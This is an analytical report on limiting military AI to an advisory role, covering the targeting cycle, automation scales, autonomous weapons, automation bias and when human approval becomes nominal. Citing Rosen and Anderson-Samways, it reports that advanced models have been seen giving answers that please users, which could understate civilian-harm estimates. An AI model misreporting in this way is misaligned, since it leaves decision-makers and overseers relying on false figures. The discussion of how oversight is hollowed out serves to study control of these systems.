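# Should military AI only advise? The line between machine advice and human decision in defence

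## What it means for military AI to advise

An AI decision-support system is software that collects, sorts or interprets data, or recommends options, for a person who makes the decision. Armed forces use or plan to use such systems to route supplies, forecast an opponent's movements, set priorities in medical care and choose targets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, report that most military versions are still in research and development, though forces have already used some in the wars in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. Choosing targets is the contested use because a wrong output can lead to someone's death.

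Many governments, companies and campaigners favour an advisory limit on AI in defence: a rule that AI may inform or recommend but may not itself start or carry out a use of force. Frank Whitworth, speaking as director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, described his agency's targeting software as a "tool for decision-making, not a decision-maker". Nadibaidze quotes the remark in *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making* and doubts that having a human present resolves much.

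Armed forces considering whether to limit AI to advice must decide whether the limit is worth what they might lose by it, and what counts as advice. A recommendation is plainly advice when a commander has a day to consider it and a staff to check it. The same recommendation is harder to classify when it reaches a junior officer who has twenty seconds to decide, no other source of information and a superior who expects approval.

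### The targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the sequence of finding a possible target, identifying it, approving it, striking it and assessing the result. Armed forces divide it in different ways. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, condense several published doctrines into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, executing the mission, and assessing it. The 2021 edition of the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* lists six steps for unplanned targets: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) traces the phrase to a 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, who predicted that it would become possible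 to find, track and target anything that moves on the surface of the Earth.

Staff usually take three or four days to prepare a planned strike. For an unplanned one, they may have to complete all six steps in minutes, and this is where software that saves time is most attractive. In a hypothetical case, rockets have been landing on a base, and a drone is watching the valley they seem to come from. A truck stands in an orchard three hundred metres from a village, with something long under a tarpaulin.

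Finding a target means detecting a candidate, something that may deserve attention. Commanders set the priorities and tell the sensor crews where to look. Object-detection software can go through the drone's video much faster than a person can and mark every vehicle shaped like a launcher, but many of the vehicles it marks will not be launchers. Suppose that ten thousand vehicles pass under the cameras in a week and that ten of them are launchers. The software catches nine of the ten and wrongly marks one in a hundred of the rest. Its maker could truthfully advertise it as 99 per cent accurate, yet it makes about a hundred false marks and nine correct ones, so only about one mark in twelve is right.

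Fixing the target means turning more sensors on the truck to confirm what it is and exactly where it stands. The U.S. Air Force distinguishes three levels of identification before an attack: whether the thing is friendly, hostile or neutral; what type of vehicle or aircraft it is; and, where possible, what the people in it intend. A classifier trained on pictures of launchers helps identify the type. Other software can compare the truck's position with the radar tracks of last night's rockets to help judge whether it is hostile. Intent is harder to identify. Bode (2025) points out in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that the outputs of these systems lack the context people normally need to make sense of human behaviour. For example, a farmer moving irrigation pipe at dusk can look a lot like a rocket crew when seen from four thousand metres.

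When the truck drives off, staff have to track it, which means keeping continuous watch on it. If they lose it, they may have to fix it again, or even find it again. Software can follow the truck from one camera to the next and, after it has gone under trees, pick the most likely match among the vehicles that emerge. If the match is wrong, the label "launcher" moves to another vehicle, perhaps one parked beside a bakery, and everyone who looks at the screen afterwards sees that vehicle as a confirmed launcher. In Iraq and Afghanistan, analysts also found it useful to track targets backwards through recorded sensor data to where they had started, such as a base camp.

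The step the Air Force calls "target" includes most of what people ordinarily mean by deciding, and it can take the longest. Staff settle what effect they want, choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians. They check the plan against the law of war, the no-strike list and the rules of engagement, which are the orders that limit when and how a force may fight. Then they ask for approval. A commander can delegate the authority to approve, but certain sensitive targets need approval from someone above the commander of the whole joint force. Software can compare the truck's position with the no-strike list, estimate how many people are in the nearest houses, and propose a smaller bomb or a later hour. According to Blanchard and Bruun, one US start-up has advertised a chatbot that helps its user choose the munition for a given target.

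To engage a target, staff confirm that it is hostile and send the order to the weapon's operator, who has to receive and understand it. Under an advisory limit, the software may compute an aiming point, but a person releases the weapon. To assess the strike, programs can compare images from before and after it, and staff may recommend a second strike based on the comparison. This assessment is probably the last point at which anyone in the chain will find out if the target was harmless, such as irrigation pipe under a tarpaulin.

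Real operations are less orderly. The steps overlap and repeat, and when an armed drone finds the target, its crew may complete the approval and attack steps without lengthy coordination. Even when the steps happen in order, the officer who approves the strike is judging a case that software helped to build. The software picked out the truck from thousands of vehicles, classified it, identified it again after trees hid it, and counted the neighbours. Blanchard and Bruun similarly observe that programs that rank targets influence which potential targets a user sees.

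International humanitarian law puts three duties on the people who plan and approve the strike. They are set out in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions and bind states outside that treaty, including the United States, largely as custom. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects, so the officer needs good grounds for thinking that the truck is a launcher. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian death, injury and damage would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attackers anticipate, so a launcher they may lawfully hit in the orchard may be off limits beside a full school. Precaution requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that keep civilian harm down, warn civilians where circumstances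 permit, and call off the strike if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Software can supply some of the inputs, such as the probability that the truck is a launcher or a count of people nearby. It is harder for software to judge whether harm would be excessive, because lives and military advantage have no common unit, or what is feasible, because that depends on what else the staff could have checked in the time they had.

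### Four functions a machine can take over

The truck shows that "using AI in targeting" covers very different jobs. Engineers have a standard way of separating them, from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, in which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work that people and machines share into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying the decision out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, so one machine can be highly automated in analysis and not at all in action. Parasuraman and his colleagues argued that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", so they wanted designers to judge any proposed level of automation first by its effect on the performance of the people involved, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences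 of its errors.

The paper reproduced a ten-point scale of automation for decision selection, which Sheridan had developed earlier with William Verplank. At level 1 the machine gives no help. It offers a complete set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before it proceeds. From level 7 upwards it acts without asking and tells people less at each level, until at level 10 it ignores them.

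An advisory limit clearly permits level 4 and rules out level 6. Level 5 is harder to classify because the machine carries out the attack, but only after a person presses a button. Much of the dispute over what counts as advice is about whether that person started the attack or merely allowed it.

Four kinds of system illustrate how the model works in practice. An image classifier labels what a picture contains. A ranked target list orders possible targets by priority. A course-of-action generator drafts plans that specify which unit attacks what, when and with which weapon. A self-defence gun is a warship's radar-guided cannon for shooting down incoming missiles, which arrive too fast for a crew to aim at by hand. The ratings are rough, and a particular product might deserve different ones.

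| System | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Selecting a decision | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Low: people or other machines supply the pictures | High | None | None |
| Ranked target list | High: combines many data feeds | High | Low to middling: orders the candidates | None |
| Course-of-action generator | Middling: works from data that staff or other programs supply | High | Middling: offers a few plans or recommends one | None |
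| Self-defence gun in automatic mode | High | High | High | High |

The gun is the only one of the four that an advisory limit would clearly cover. The ranked list needs the closest attention because it looks like analysis. Suppose it holds two hundred names or places and the staff have time to examine thirty. The ranking has then excluded the other hundred and seventy for the day without any person rejecting them. On the ten-point scale, the machine has narrowed the options, which is level 3, even if its makers think of it as a way of displaying information.

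Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with a colleague's suggestion that models of this sort, built on stages of human information processing, may not describe what operators of complex systems actually do, so that the models' predictions differ from real-life observations. Bode objects to listing what people and machines each do best and dividing the labour accordingly, a habit she finds in US and British military planning and links to this engineering tradition. Such lists assume that the strengths on each side are fixed. In her view the division also creates weaknesses, notably in human vigilance, when a person's job shrinks to watching a machine that is usually right. The objection is sound, but it applies more to the lists than to Parasuraman and colleagues, who started from the premise that automation changes what people do. Their model is useful for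 describing which functions a machine performs, but it is a poor guide to how a tired officer will behave when the machine's answer is already on the screen.

### Autonomous weapons and the human in the loop

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, uses a nearly identical definition in its directive on autonomy in weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that no definition is internationally agreed. The American categories depend on what the operator does and take little account of how sophisticated the technology is. A weapon can therefore be autonomous without containing any AI, and some classifications include landmines.

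In Blanchard and Bruun's account, an autonomous weapon "selects" a target by applying a general decision that people made in advance. They might decide, for example, that radar-emitting vehicles inside a certain area are targets, and the weapon applies that decision to whatever particular vehicle its sensors pick up. A decision-support system leaves the particular decision to its user. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a school bus, it attacks the bus unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system does damage only if a person believes it and acts on it. This is the basic case for regarding advice as safer, and its strength depends on how likely the person is to notice the mistake.

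That person's position is usually described in relation to a loop. With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a supervising person stops it, and Bode adds that the supervisor may have only a short time to do so. With the human off the loop, nobody approves or supervises. Writers disagree about whether a weapon with a human on the loop is autonomous. Bode reserves "autonomous weapon" for systems with the human off the loop, while Blanchard and Bruun also count weapons that an operator supervises and can override, because they work without the operator's input. Under Blanchard and Bruun's usage, which fits the definition above better, the self-defence gun is an autonomous weapon even with a sailor standing by to switch it off.

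Some military systems can switch between advising an operator and acting on their own. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator launches the missile, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages the target it has selected without waiting for the operator. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the line between decision support and autonomous weapons depends on how a force configures and commands a system at a given moment, as well as on what the manufacturer built. An advisory limit that only listed forbidden products would not cover how forces use the permitted ones.

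Others want to redraw the line. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, argues that different groups use "autonomous weapons" to mean different things and routinely confuse it with related terms, and calls for tighter wording. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, goes further, arguing that the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and determines when to strike is a weapon system in its own right, whatever drone or missile delivers the explosive. If governments accepted that, some of what they now buy as decision support could come under the rules for weapons.

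A person in the loop may still have little influence over the decision. Many states and campaigners ask for meaningful human control, by which they mean that a person understands a use of force and can direct and stop it. Bode warns that adding somebody at the end of a largely automatic process produces only the appearance of such control. This report uses "nominal approval" to mean approval by a person who lacks the time, information or authority to refuse. In the case of the truck, an officer who sees a red box marked "launcher" and a button, but cannot call up the video from before the truck went under the trees, is formally in the loop but lacks the information to refuse.

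### Too much trust and too little

Even a person with time and authority can use advice badly. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, and Kahn and colleagues describe two forms of it. In an error of commission, the user follows wrong advice. For example, the officer approves a strike on the pipe truck because the software labelled it a launcher, perhaps despite contrary evidence in plain view. In an error of omission, the user fails to act because the machine raised no alert. The same officer, watching for red boxes, overlooks the real launcher two fields away that the detector missed. Errors of omission are harder to catch afterwards because there is no bad recommendation on file.

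Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is rejecting a machine's advice when following it would have been better. In a targeting cell, it too can kill civilians. If the software correctly warns that a clinic lies inside the blast radius, and the officer ignores the warning because last week's warnings were wrong, the officer has trusted the software too little. Kahn and colleagues treat the two failings as distinct. Someone strongly prone to automation bias can hardly be averse to machines as well, but someone without the bias is not necessarily averse and may rely on the system about as much as it deserves. How often officers agree with a machine therefore does not show whether they are biased or judging independently, unless it is also known how often the machine was right.

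Automation bias gets far more of the attention. One reason, according to Kahn and colleagues, is that today's AI tends to fail by producing plausible falsehoods rather than by obviously breaking down, which makes misplaced trust the more pressing worry. They also cite psychological research in which people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same. Bode adds that uncritical deference grows under pressure and stress, which are both common in war.

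There is less agreement about where the fault lies. Kahn and colleagues see automation bias as mainly a problem of human factors and training. They think critics too often blame the software for what is really human error, except where standing procedures tell operators to follow it without thinking. Blanchard and Bruun hold that the risk of distorted judgment may come from how the system is designed. Both explanations can apply to the same strike, but they call for different remedies. Training might teach the officer that only one mark in twelve is right, but it would not put the missing stretch of video on the screen.

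## The case for an advisory limit and the case against it

An advisory limit slows a force down and will sometimes make it lose a target, so its supporters need a reason to leave the decision to fire to a person. They argue partly from results, saying that fewer people will die by mistake, and partly from what attackers owe the people under fire, whatever the results. Writers on both sides switch between these two kinds of argument, which makes it hard to tell what evidence would change their minds.

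### Arguments for the limit

The most common argument concerns mistakes, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Targeting software makes mistakes that its users cannot predict.
2. A person who checks its output will notice some of them.
3. Nobody can undo a strike.
4. Therefore a force that requires approval before each strike will kill fewer people by mistake than one that lets the software strike on its own.

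Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, give the example of a security service that flags possible threats with an opaque recognition program, meaning one whose users cannot follow how it gets from input to output. The program flags an unarmed person, but an officer looks at the footage, sees no weapon, and nothing further happens. If the program were inside an autonomous weapon beyond radio range, the same mistake could lead to an attack that nobody could halt.

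The example favours the argument because the officer had the footage, had time to watch it, and the mistake was visible on the screen. The strength of the argument depends on the wrong-advice acceptance rate, the share of a system's wrong recommendations that the human reviewer approves. Suppose that in the week of launcher-hunting described earlier, with a hundred false marks and nine correct ones, the force attacks every mark the reviewer approves. A reviewer who approves a tenth of the false marks cuts the mistaken strikes from a hundred to ten, while one who approves nine-tenths cuts them only to ninety. Either reviewer may also reject some of the nine real launchers, which will then keep firing rockets.

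Another argument for an advisory limit is that somebody should answer for an attack that kills people unlawfully. A machine cannot, since it has no capacity for moral responsibility, so a person has to make the decision. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, holds a legal version of this view. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) maintains that people must determine whether the attacks they plan, approve or carry out are lawful, and that they remain accountable for that judgment.

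Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, replies that armed forces already have rules for assigning responsibility when a ship runs aground or a plane crashes, and will write similar ones for commanders who use autonomous systems. If she is right, holding someone responsible does not by itself require a person to approve each strike. It is harder to say whether the person held responsible deserves the blame. Blanchard and Bruun point out that the user of an autonomous weapon has to judge its likely effects from a distance, and that it can cause harm the user could not foresee or had no duty to foresee. Punishing someone for that seems unfair. But an officer who has twenty seconds to approve a target marked by a red box on a screen is hardly better able to judge the effects, so nominal approval does not solve the problem either.

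In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) argues that weighing civilian harm against military advantage takes ethical and contextual reasoning, while software works by turning things into numbers, so a commander who relies on it may end up replacing the judgment the law requires with a calculation. Armed forces had already introduced the "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", a threshold for the civilian casualties that staff expect from a strike, and she regards AI as the next step in this habit of quantifying such judgments.

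Wood and Rebera go further and argue that the human feel for a situation can't be codified, because engineers would probably have built it into the machines if they could write it down as rules. A targeting system might correctly identify enemy soldiers as lawful targets and still miss a reason not to shoot them, perhaps that they are washing in a river with their rifles on the bank. The example is plausible, but the inference is weak. Machine learning has produced systems that do many things nobody could write rules for, so a skill can resist codification and still be learnable. The ICRC's position is more secure because it does not depend on what machines can do. If the law requires a person to make the judgment, a program that always agreed with the best commander would still not satisfy the law.

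Even so, the legal argument does not obviously require approval of every shot. A commander might be able to judge proportionality in advance for a stretch of empty sea. The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons only if they are unpredictable or target people, and to restrict the rest, for example to military objects in places without civilians. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that in August 2026 the UN and the ICRC jointly called "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" a moral red line. This objection is purely moral, and it does not apply to shooting down a missile.

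Supporters also argue that a slower decision chain leaves time to de-escalate. The ICRC warns that faster operations raise the risk of miscalculation and escalation, and Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, said much the same in dpa-AFX's *AI On Track To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare*. This supports an advisory limit only if requiring a person's approval would slow things down enough for somebody to discover that a radar track was a flock of birds, or for one president to telephone another. That is doubtful, because the acceleration the ICRC describes comes from systems that advise. A force could use them to propose a hundred targets in a morning, have officers approve the targets one at a time, and still respect the limit. Delay also has its own dangers, because a commander who doubts that his defences will react in time has a reason to hit the launcher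 first.

The argument from unreliability may not hold indefinitely. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, argues that machine-learning systems fail without warning when conditions differ from those in their training data, and that an enemy will try to create such conditions. It concludes that a person should approve each engagement except in carefully justified cases. ARI's best example is Maven, the Pentagon's flagship AI project, whose image-recognition software first learned from footage of the American war in Afghanistan. When Russia invaded Ukraine, American staff tried to use Maven to track refugee movements, but it was not useful, and developers had to add satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. ARI also cites an example of deliberate interference, in which researchers put tape on a stop sign and caused a program to confidently classify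 it as a speed limit sign. The ICRC adds that training data can lose its value soon after a war begins, because each side keeps changing its behaviour to surprise the other.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026), who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, writes that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and others regard such gaps as temporary. Ramos disagrees, at least about fighting on the ground, where he thinks machines lack judgment and more data will not supply it. If Schmidt is right, this argument for the limit weakens as models improve. The argument also has a problem with current models. By ARI's own account, operators cannot be relied on to spot these failures as they happen. If a reviewer cannot tell a confident wrong answer from a confident right one, the same unreliability is a reason to distrust the machine's advice.

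### Arguments against the limit

A strict advisory limit is hardest to justify in missile defence. An incoming missile can leave a crew only seconds to respond, too little time for a person to check and approve each shot, and a ship that waits may sink with everyone aboard. The crew must therefore be free to let the guns fire automatically.

Most supporters of the limit concede this. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is little to confuse them. ARI wants Congress to set a minimum time for human decisions but would exempt time-critical defences. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* treats air defence as special because it works in a narrow range of conditions, to parameters that people set beforehand. Some of these defences do not use machine learning. ARI describes the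 Patriot and the Navy's Aegis as running on fixed if-then rules, so a limit on "AI" might miss them but cover a newer gun that does the same job. Wood and Rebera therefore have good reason to want writers to name the system they mean instead of saying "AI".

The main disagreement is over how far the exemption should extend. A crew may have as little time to respond to a drone over a town as to a missile at sea, but they could hit far more by mistake over a town. A force might also describe an attack on a launcher as defensive by arguing that the launcher was about to fire.

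Opponents of the limit also argue that an enemy will try to jam the radio link between a drone and its operator. A drone that has to wait for approval is useless once the link is cut, so a force that wants to keep fighting under jamming must let its drones act alone. ARI calls this the strongest operational case for autonomy, but objects that when the link is down, nobody can call the weapon back and a mistake is most dangerous. The ICRC also accepts that autonomy has this advantage, but replies that AI makes it harder for people to understand, predict and control what the weapon will do.

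The advantage may be smaller than it looks, though neither reply shows that it is small. ARI quotes Paul Scharre, an expert on autonomous weapons, who argues that people need only authorise a weapon's targets, not steer it. An officer could approve one particular tank before launch and let the drone home in on it after the link drops, much as existing fire-and-forget missiles do. An advisory limit that counts the launch as the person's decision would allow this. But it would rule out sending a drone into a jammed area to look for tanks nobody has seen yet, which is the only reason some armies want autonomous drones.

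The argument from competition can be made against almost any restraint in war. The side that observes, decides and acts faster has an advantage. Some adversaries will not accept an advisory limit, so a force that does will be slower and may lose. ARI thinks this reasoning is behind the Pentagon's haste, including its refusal to accept limits that the AI company Anthropic wanted to keep on the use of its models.

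The size of the advantage depends on how much of the total time approval takes. If the staff spend forty minutes finding and checking a target and thirty seconds approving it, abolishing the approval gains them almost nothing. If drones are fighting drones, thirty seconds may decide the outcome. Speed also brings a risk, since an opponent who can predict an autonomous system can manipulate it, as ARI observes. War on the Rocks argues that good oversight is itself a strategic advantage for Western states, whose alliances depend partly on their reputation for restraint. That seems right over a decade, though it would be little help to a brigade that is losing this week. The premise about adversaries supports a treaty that binds both sides at least as well as it supports abandoning the limit.

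The most serious moral argument against the limit starts from the record of human beings:

1. Tired, frightened and misinformed people kill civilians and their own comrades.
2. For some tasks, a machine acting alone will eventually make fewer such mistakes than a person, or than a person with a machine's advice.
3. Where two methods achieve the same military end, an attacker ought to use the one that kills fewer innocent people.
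4. Therefore, for those tasks, requiring a person's approval will be wrong.

Dorsey cites a 2023 article by Meerveld and colleagues whose title, *The Irresponsibility of Not Using AI in the Military*, sums up this argument. Kahn gives an example of people already deferring to a machine. When an F/A-18 leaves an aircraft carrier by catapult, the Navy tells the pilot to keep his hands off the stick, because the flight computer sets the angle better than he can and his corrections make a crash more likely. The pilot remains responsible and watches closely. However, a catapult launch is a physics problem, the Navy has done it many times, and everyone agrees on what counts as success. Deciding whether the man in the orchard is a fighter is a different kind of problem, and after the strike there may be nobody left who can confirm the answer.

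Ramos's combat experience gives his opinion more weight than most. In August 2009 his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He gave permission to fire, his men fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he still wants machines only to inform such decisions and a person to make them.

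His position is consistent, because advice alone could provide much of the benefit claimed in the argument. The ICRC suggests tools that track civilians or recognise protective emblems and alert the troops, which an advisory limit plainly permits. The limit might even permit a program that locked the trigger whenever it recognised a red cross on a roof, since the program would do more than advise but would not start or carry out a use of force.

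An advisory limit cannot prevent algorithm aversion, because it lets officers reject a correct warning that a machine with the final say would have enforced. This counts against the limit only if the officer and the machine together do worse than the machine alone. An officer who rejects some good recommendations may reject many more bad ones, in which case the two together still do better.

### The objection that the limit is too weak

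Other critics say the advisory limit permits too much. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, note that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They argue that such software has escaped scrutiny because of a "flawed presumption" that it preserves human judgment, since it shapes the use of force but does not execute it. In their view, the software arranges the choices before any human sees them.

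They illustrate this with an analyst who asks a system for targets and gets back a ranked list, each entry with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of civilian harm. She picks one and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the system offers a revised plan that uses aircraft already overhead, and flags that their bomb has a larger blast radius. An officer, a commander and a military lawyer weigh the risk of losing the target against the added risk to civilians. They deliberate carefully, but every figure they use came from the software. If the system had learned to give answers that pleased its users, its estimate of harm might be too low, and their decision would rest on the wrong figures. Rosen and Anderson-Samways say that researchers have seen failures of this type in experiments with advanced models. Their claim that the same failures could occur in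 military operations is a plausible extrapolation.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) goes further, asking states to stop using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until they have rules that guarantee, among other things, meaningful human control and informed deliberation. One premise is that a commander who cannot test the machine's picture of the world may be applying the law to a false one. Another is that, although the law requires only feasible precautions, a force cannot plead lack of time if it chose a method of fighting that leaves none. The second premise is persuasive for a planned bombing campaign, but less so when the enemy sets the pace.

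Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, base a similar objection on reports of Israel's practice since October 2023. They argue that advisory systems now help identify, select and nominate targets, and can constrain or even exclude human involvement in legally significant decisions. Bode thinks the problem goes deeper than a badly placed reviewer, because agency in targeting is spread across many people and linked systems in many places, and she doubts it has a straightforward fix. Michael O'Flaherty, the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner, says control may become a formality when soldiers hand decisions to machines they believe to be more accurate than themselves, according to Digi24's *Consiliul Europei cere „dezarmarea” inteligenței artificiale*. If so, improving the machine could make human approval less meaningful.

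Defenders of advisory systems can reply that commanders have always chosen from options somebody else prepared, and that intelligence officers also rank, omit and flatter. This reply has some weight, but a commander can ask an intelligence officer what she left out, and she is unlikely to produce a thousand targets overnight. The ICRC agrees that a user may become a "human rubber stamp", but holds that careful use of these tools can improve compliance with the law and reduce the danger to civilians. The broad moratorium Human Rights Watch proposes would give up some of that benefit if a warning about a nearby clinic counts as a "basis" for a targeting decision.

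### Must, enough, and better than nothing

Kahn says that having a human in the loop creates "a false sense of security", and Rosen and Anderson-Samways would agree. But she argues that armed forces should not generally require human control, while they want a person to review every target a machine generates. They can agree on the facts and disagree on the rule because the debate involves three separate claims, which people on all sides treat as one.

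The UN and the ICRC hold that a human must approve attacks aimed at people, and Ramos holds the same for close combat on the ground. Kahn rejects human approval as a general rule, partly because armed forces have never made it standard practice when delegating work to other machines.

Another view is that a strike is acceptable once a competent officer has approved it. Hardly anyone defends this explicitly, but it remains a working assumption. Dorsey reports that people often treat errors in advisory software as non-critical because they presume that human oversight will correct them.

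The most modest claim for an advisory limit is that human approval is better than none. This is nearly self-evident if everything else stays the same. A reviewer who stops one wrong strike in ten does some good, provided the delays and wrongly rejected targets do not do more harm. But given the presumption that Dorsey describes, adding approval may change other things. Suppose a force would let a program strike alone only if it made no more than ten false marks a week, but accepts a program that makes a hundred because an officer will check them. If the officer approves a fifth of the false marks, approval is worse than none. The officer catches eighty errors a week, but the supervised program still causes twenty mistaken strikes, while the unsupervised one would cause at most ten.

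Evidence that officers approve nearly everything the machine recommends would refute the claim that human approval is enough and weaken the claim that it is better than no approval. It would not affect the claim that a human must approve, unless that claim is defended on the grounds that humans catch errors.

| Premise | Side | Kind | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch enough wrong recommendations | For | Empirical | Experiments, records of rejected recommendations |
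| No machine should decide to kill a person | For | Moral | Argument only |
| Somebody must answer for unlawful deaths | For | Moral | Argument only |
| The person who approves has enough control to deserve the blame | For | Mixed | Time and information available; a view of fairness |
| Proportionality belongs to human judgment | For | Legal and moral | Interpretation of the law |
| Approval slows a crisis enough to calm it | For | Empirical | Past crises, war games |
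| Current models fail without warning | For | Empirical, and may change | Tests in new conditions |
| Some defences leave no time for approval | Against | Empirical | Engagement times |
| A force with the limit loses to one without it | Against | Empirical, hard to test | Recent wars, exercises |
| A machine alone would kill fewer innocent people than a person it advises | Against | Empirical | Side-by-side trials |
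| Between two methods, attackers should use the one that kills fewer innocent people | Against | Moral | Argument only |

Most of the rows are empirical, so evidence can inform much of the dispute, though good evidence isn't always available. Experimenters can measure how often a reviewer accepts wrong advice, but they can't run the same war with and without the limit. The moral premises have unwelcome consequences that the people who hold them seldom spell out. Someone who believes that no machine should ever decide to kill a person has to be willing to keep the approval step even if innocent people die as a result. If someone cares only about the number of deaths, they have to be willing to drop that step, even when the target is a man in an orchard, as soon as the machine causes fewer deaths alone.

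## Where advice turns into decision

Nobody can apply an advisory limit without some way of telling advice from decision, and people who write about military AI use at least four. They look at who takes the last step before a strike, at what the machine's output contains, at whether the person would have chosen differently without it, or at whether the person could have refused. In easy cases these tests agree. They disagree about the following outputs, which all concern the truck in the orchard:

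- An image label: a box around the truck on the drone video, with the word "launcher".
- A ranked target list, on which the truck stands fourth out of two hundred.
- A single recommended strike: this truck, this bomb, at 18:40, with one button to approve and another to reject.
- A default that runs unless vetoed: the same screen, but with an eight-second countdown in place of the approve button. At zero, the strike goes ahead.

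### Who takes the last step

Under the most common test, a machine only advises as long as a person takes the last step before the weapon fires. An advisory limit is close to this test, since it forbids AI to start or carry out a use of force. Inspectors can apply the test fairly easily by checking whether the system can fire with nobody at the controls. The label, the list and the recommended strike all count as advice, because nothing happens to the truck until an officer acts. The default counts as a decision by the machine, which seems right because the strike goes ahead without anyone's approval if the officer has fainted or the radio has failed.

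The test becomes harder to apply when several people and machines share the last few steps. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan reports what she was told by representatives of Palantir, the main contractor for the Pentagon's Maven software. They said that a person can approve a target and the system can then make the whole connection from sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on by phone or tablet. In another example, the software sends a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only has to confirm by releasing the missile.

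The pilot takes the last step here, so the arrangement passes. But the pilot may know only the target's location, and the pilot and the soldier may each assume that the other checks the target. If the weapon is an uncrewed launcher, the last human action is the soldier's tap on the tablet. Palantir's UK defence lead told Rozouvan that a human remains in the loop and that the customer decides how much to automate, within the law. As with the Patriot's two modes, an inspector would have to check how each force has set up the product.

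A designer can also pass the test with a small change. If the countdown screen gets its approve button back but still gives the officer only eight seconds, the strike becomes a recommendation the officer must approve instead of the default. This is an improvement, because the attack no longer goes ahead if the officer faints. But an officer who is awake has the same eight seconds and the same information as before, so the button alone probably doesn't turn the machine from a decision-maker into an adviser.

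### What the output contains

Blanchard and Bruun sort the outputs of decision-support systems into descriptions, predictions and prescriptions. A natural rule would treat facts as safe, recommendations as needing scrutiny and assessments as somewhere in between.

In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar argues that a system that only displays gathered information leaves the legal judgment to the person. A system that generates target profiles, she says, turns information into "weaponized data" ready for someone to authorise, and that authorisation becomes a "nominal input". She argues that the program picks out features because they correlate with those of earlier targets, and that such features may have no legal meaning. Civilians, for example, lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Whether a man is a lawful target can therefore change within an hour depending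 on what he is doing, which cannot be determined from his resemblance to known fighters.

This is a strong objection to lists of people. It is weaker for the truck, because what makes something a rocket launcher is mostly what makes it a lawful target. Villar also thinks that profiles prevent operators from learning the context, but that is true only if operators have no other way to look. An officer who can watch video of the truck for an hour can learn a good deal about it, however it was labelled.

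An output is also hard to classify as fact, assessment or recommendation without knowing the orders in force. "Vehicle, eight metres long" is close to a plain fact, and "launcher" is an assessment. But if the rules of engagement permit an attack on any launcher in the valley, the label "launcher" is nearly a recommendation, because it marks the vehicle as a permitted target. Even a plain fact can work this way. A message that a wanted man's phone has just reached a certain house contains no explicit recommendation, but everyone in the room knows the system sent it so that they could act against him.

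In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), the legal researcher Anna Greipl argues that AI outputs can affect how officers classify people under the law of war even when the outputs do not classify anyone themselves. Her example is software that looks for threats in how people walk. A disabled civilian whose way of moving was not in the training data may appear on the screen as a possible threat, and an officer who already expects threats there is unlikely to catch the mistake.

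This test fails outright when the system strikes by default. The countdown screen and the recommended strike show the same truck, bomb and time. If only content matters, they are the same kind of output, even though the countdown can end in a strike that kills people while the officer is out of the room.

### What would have happened without it

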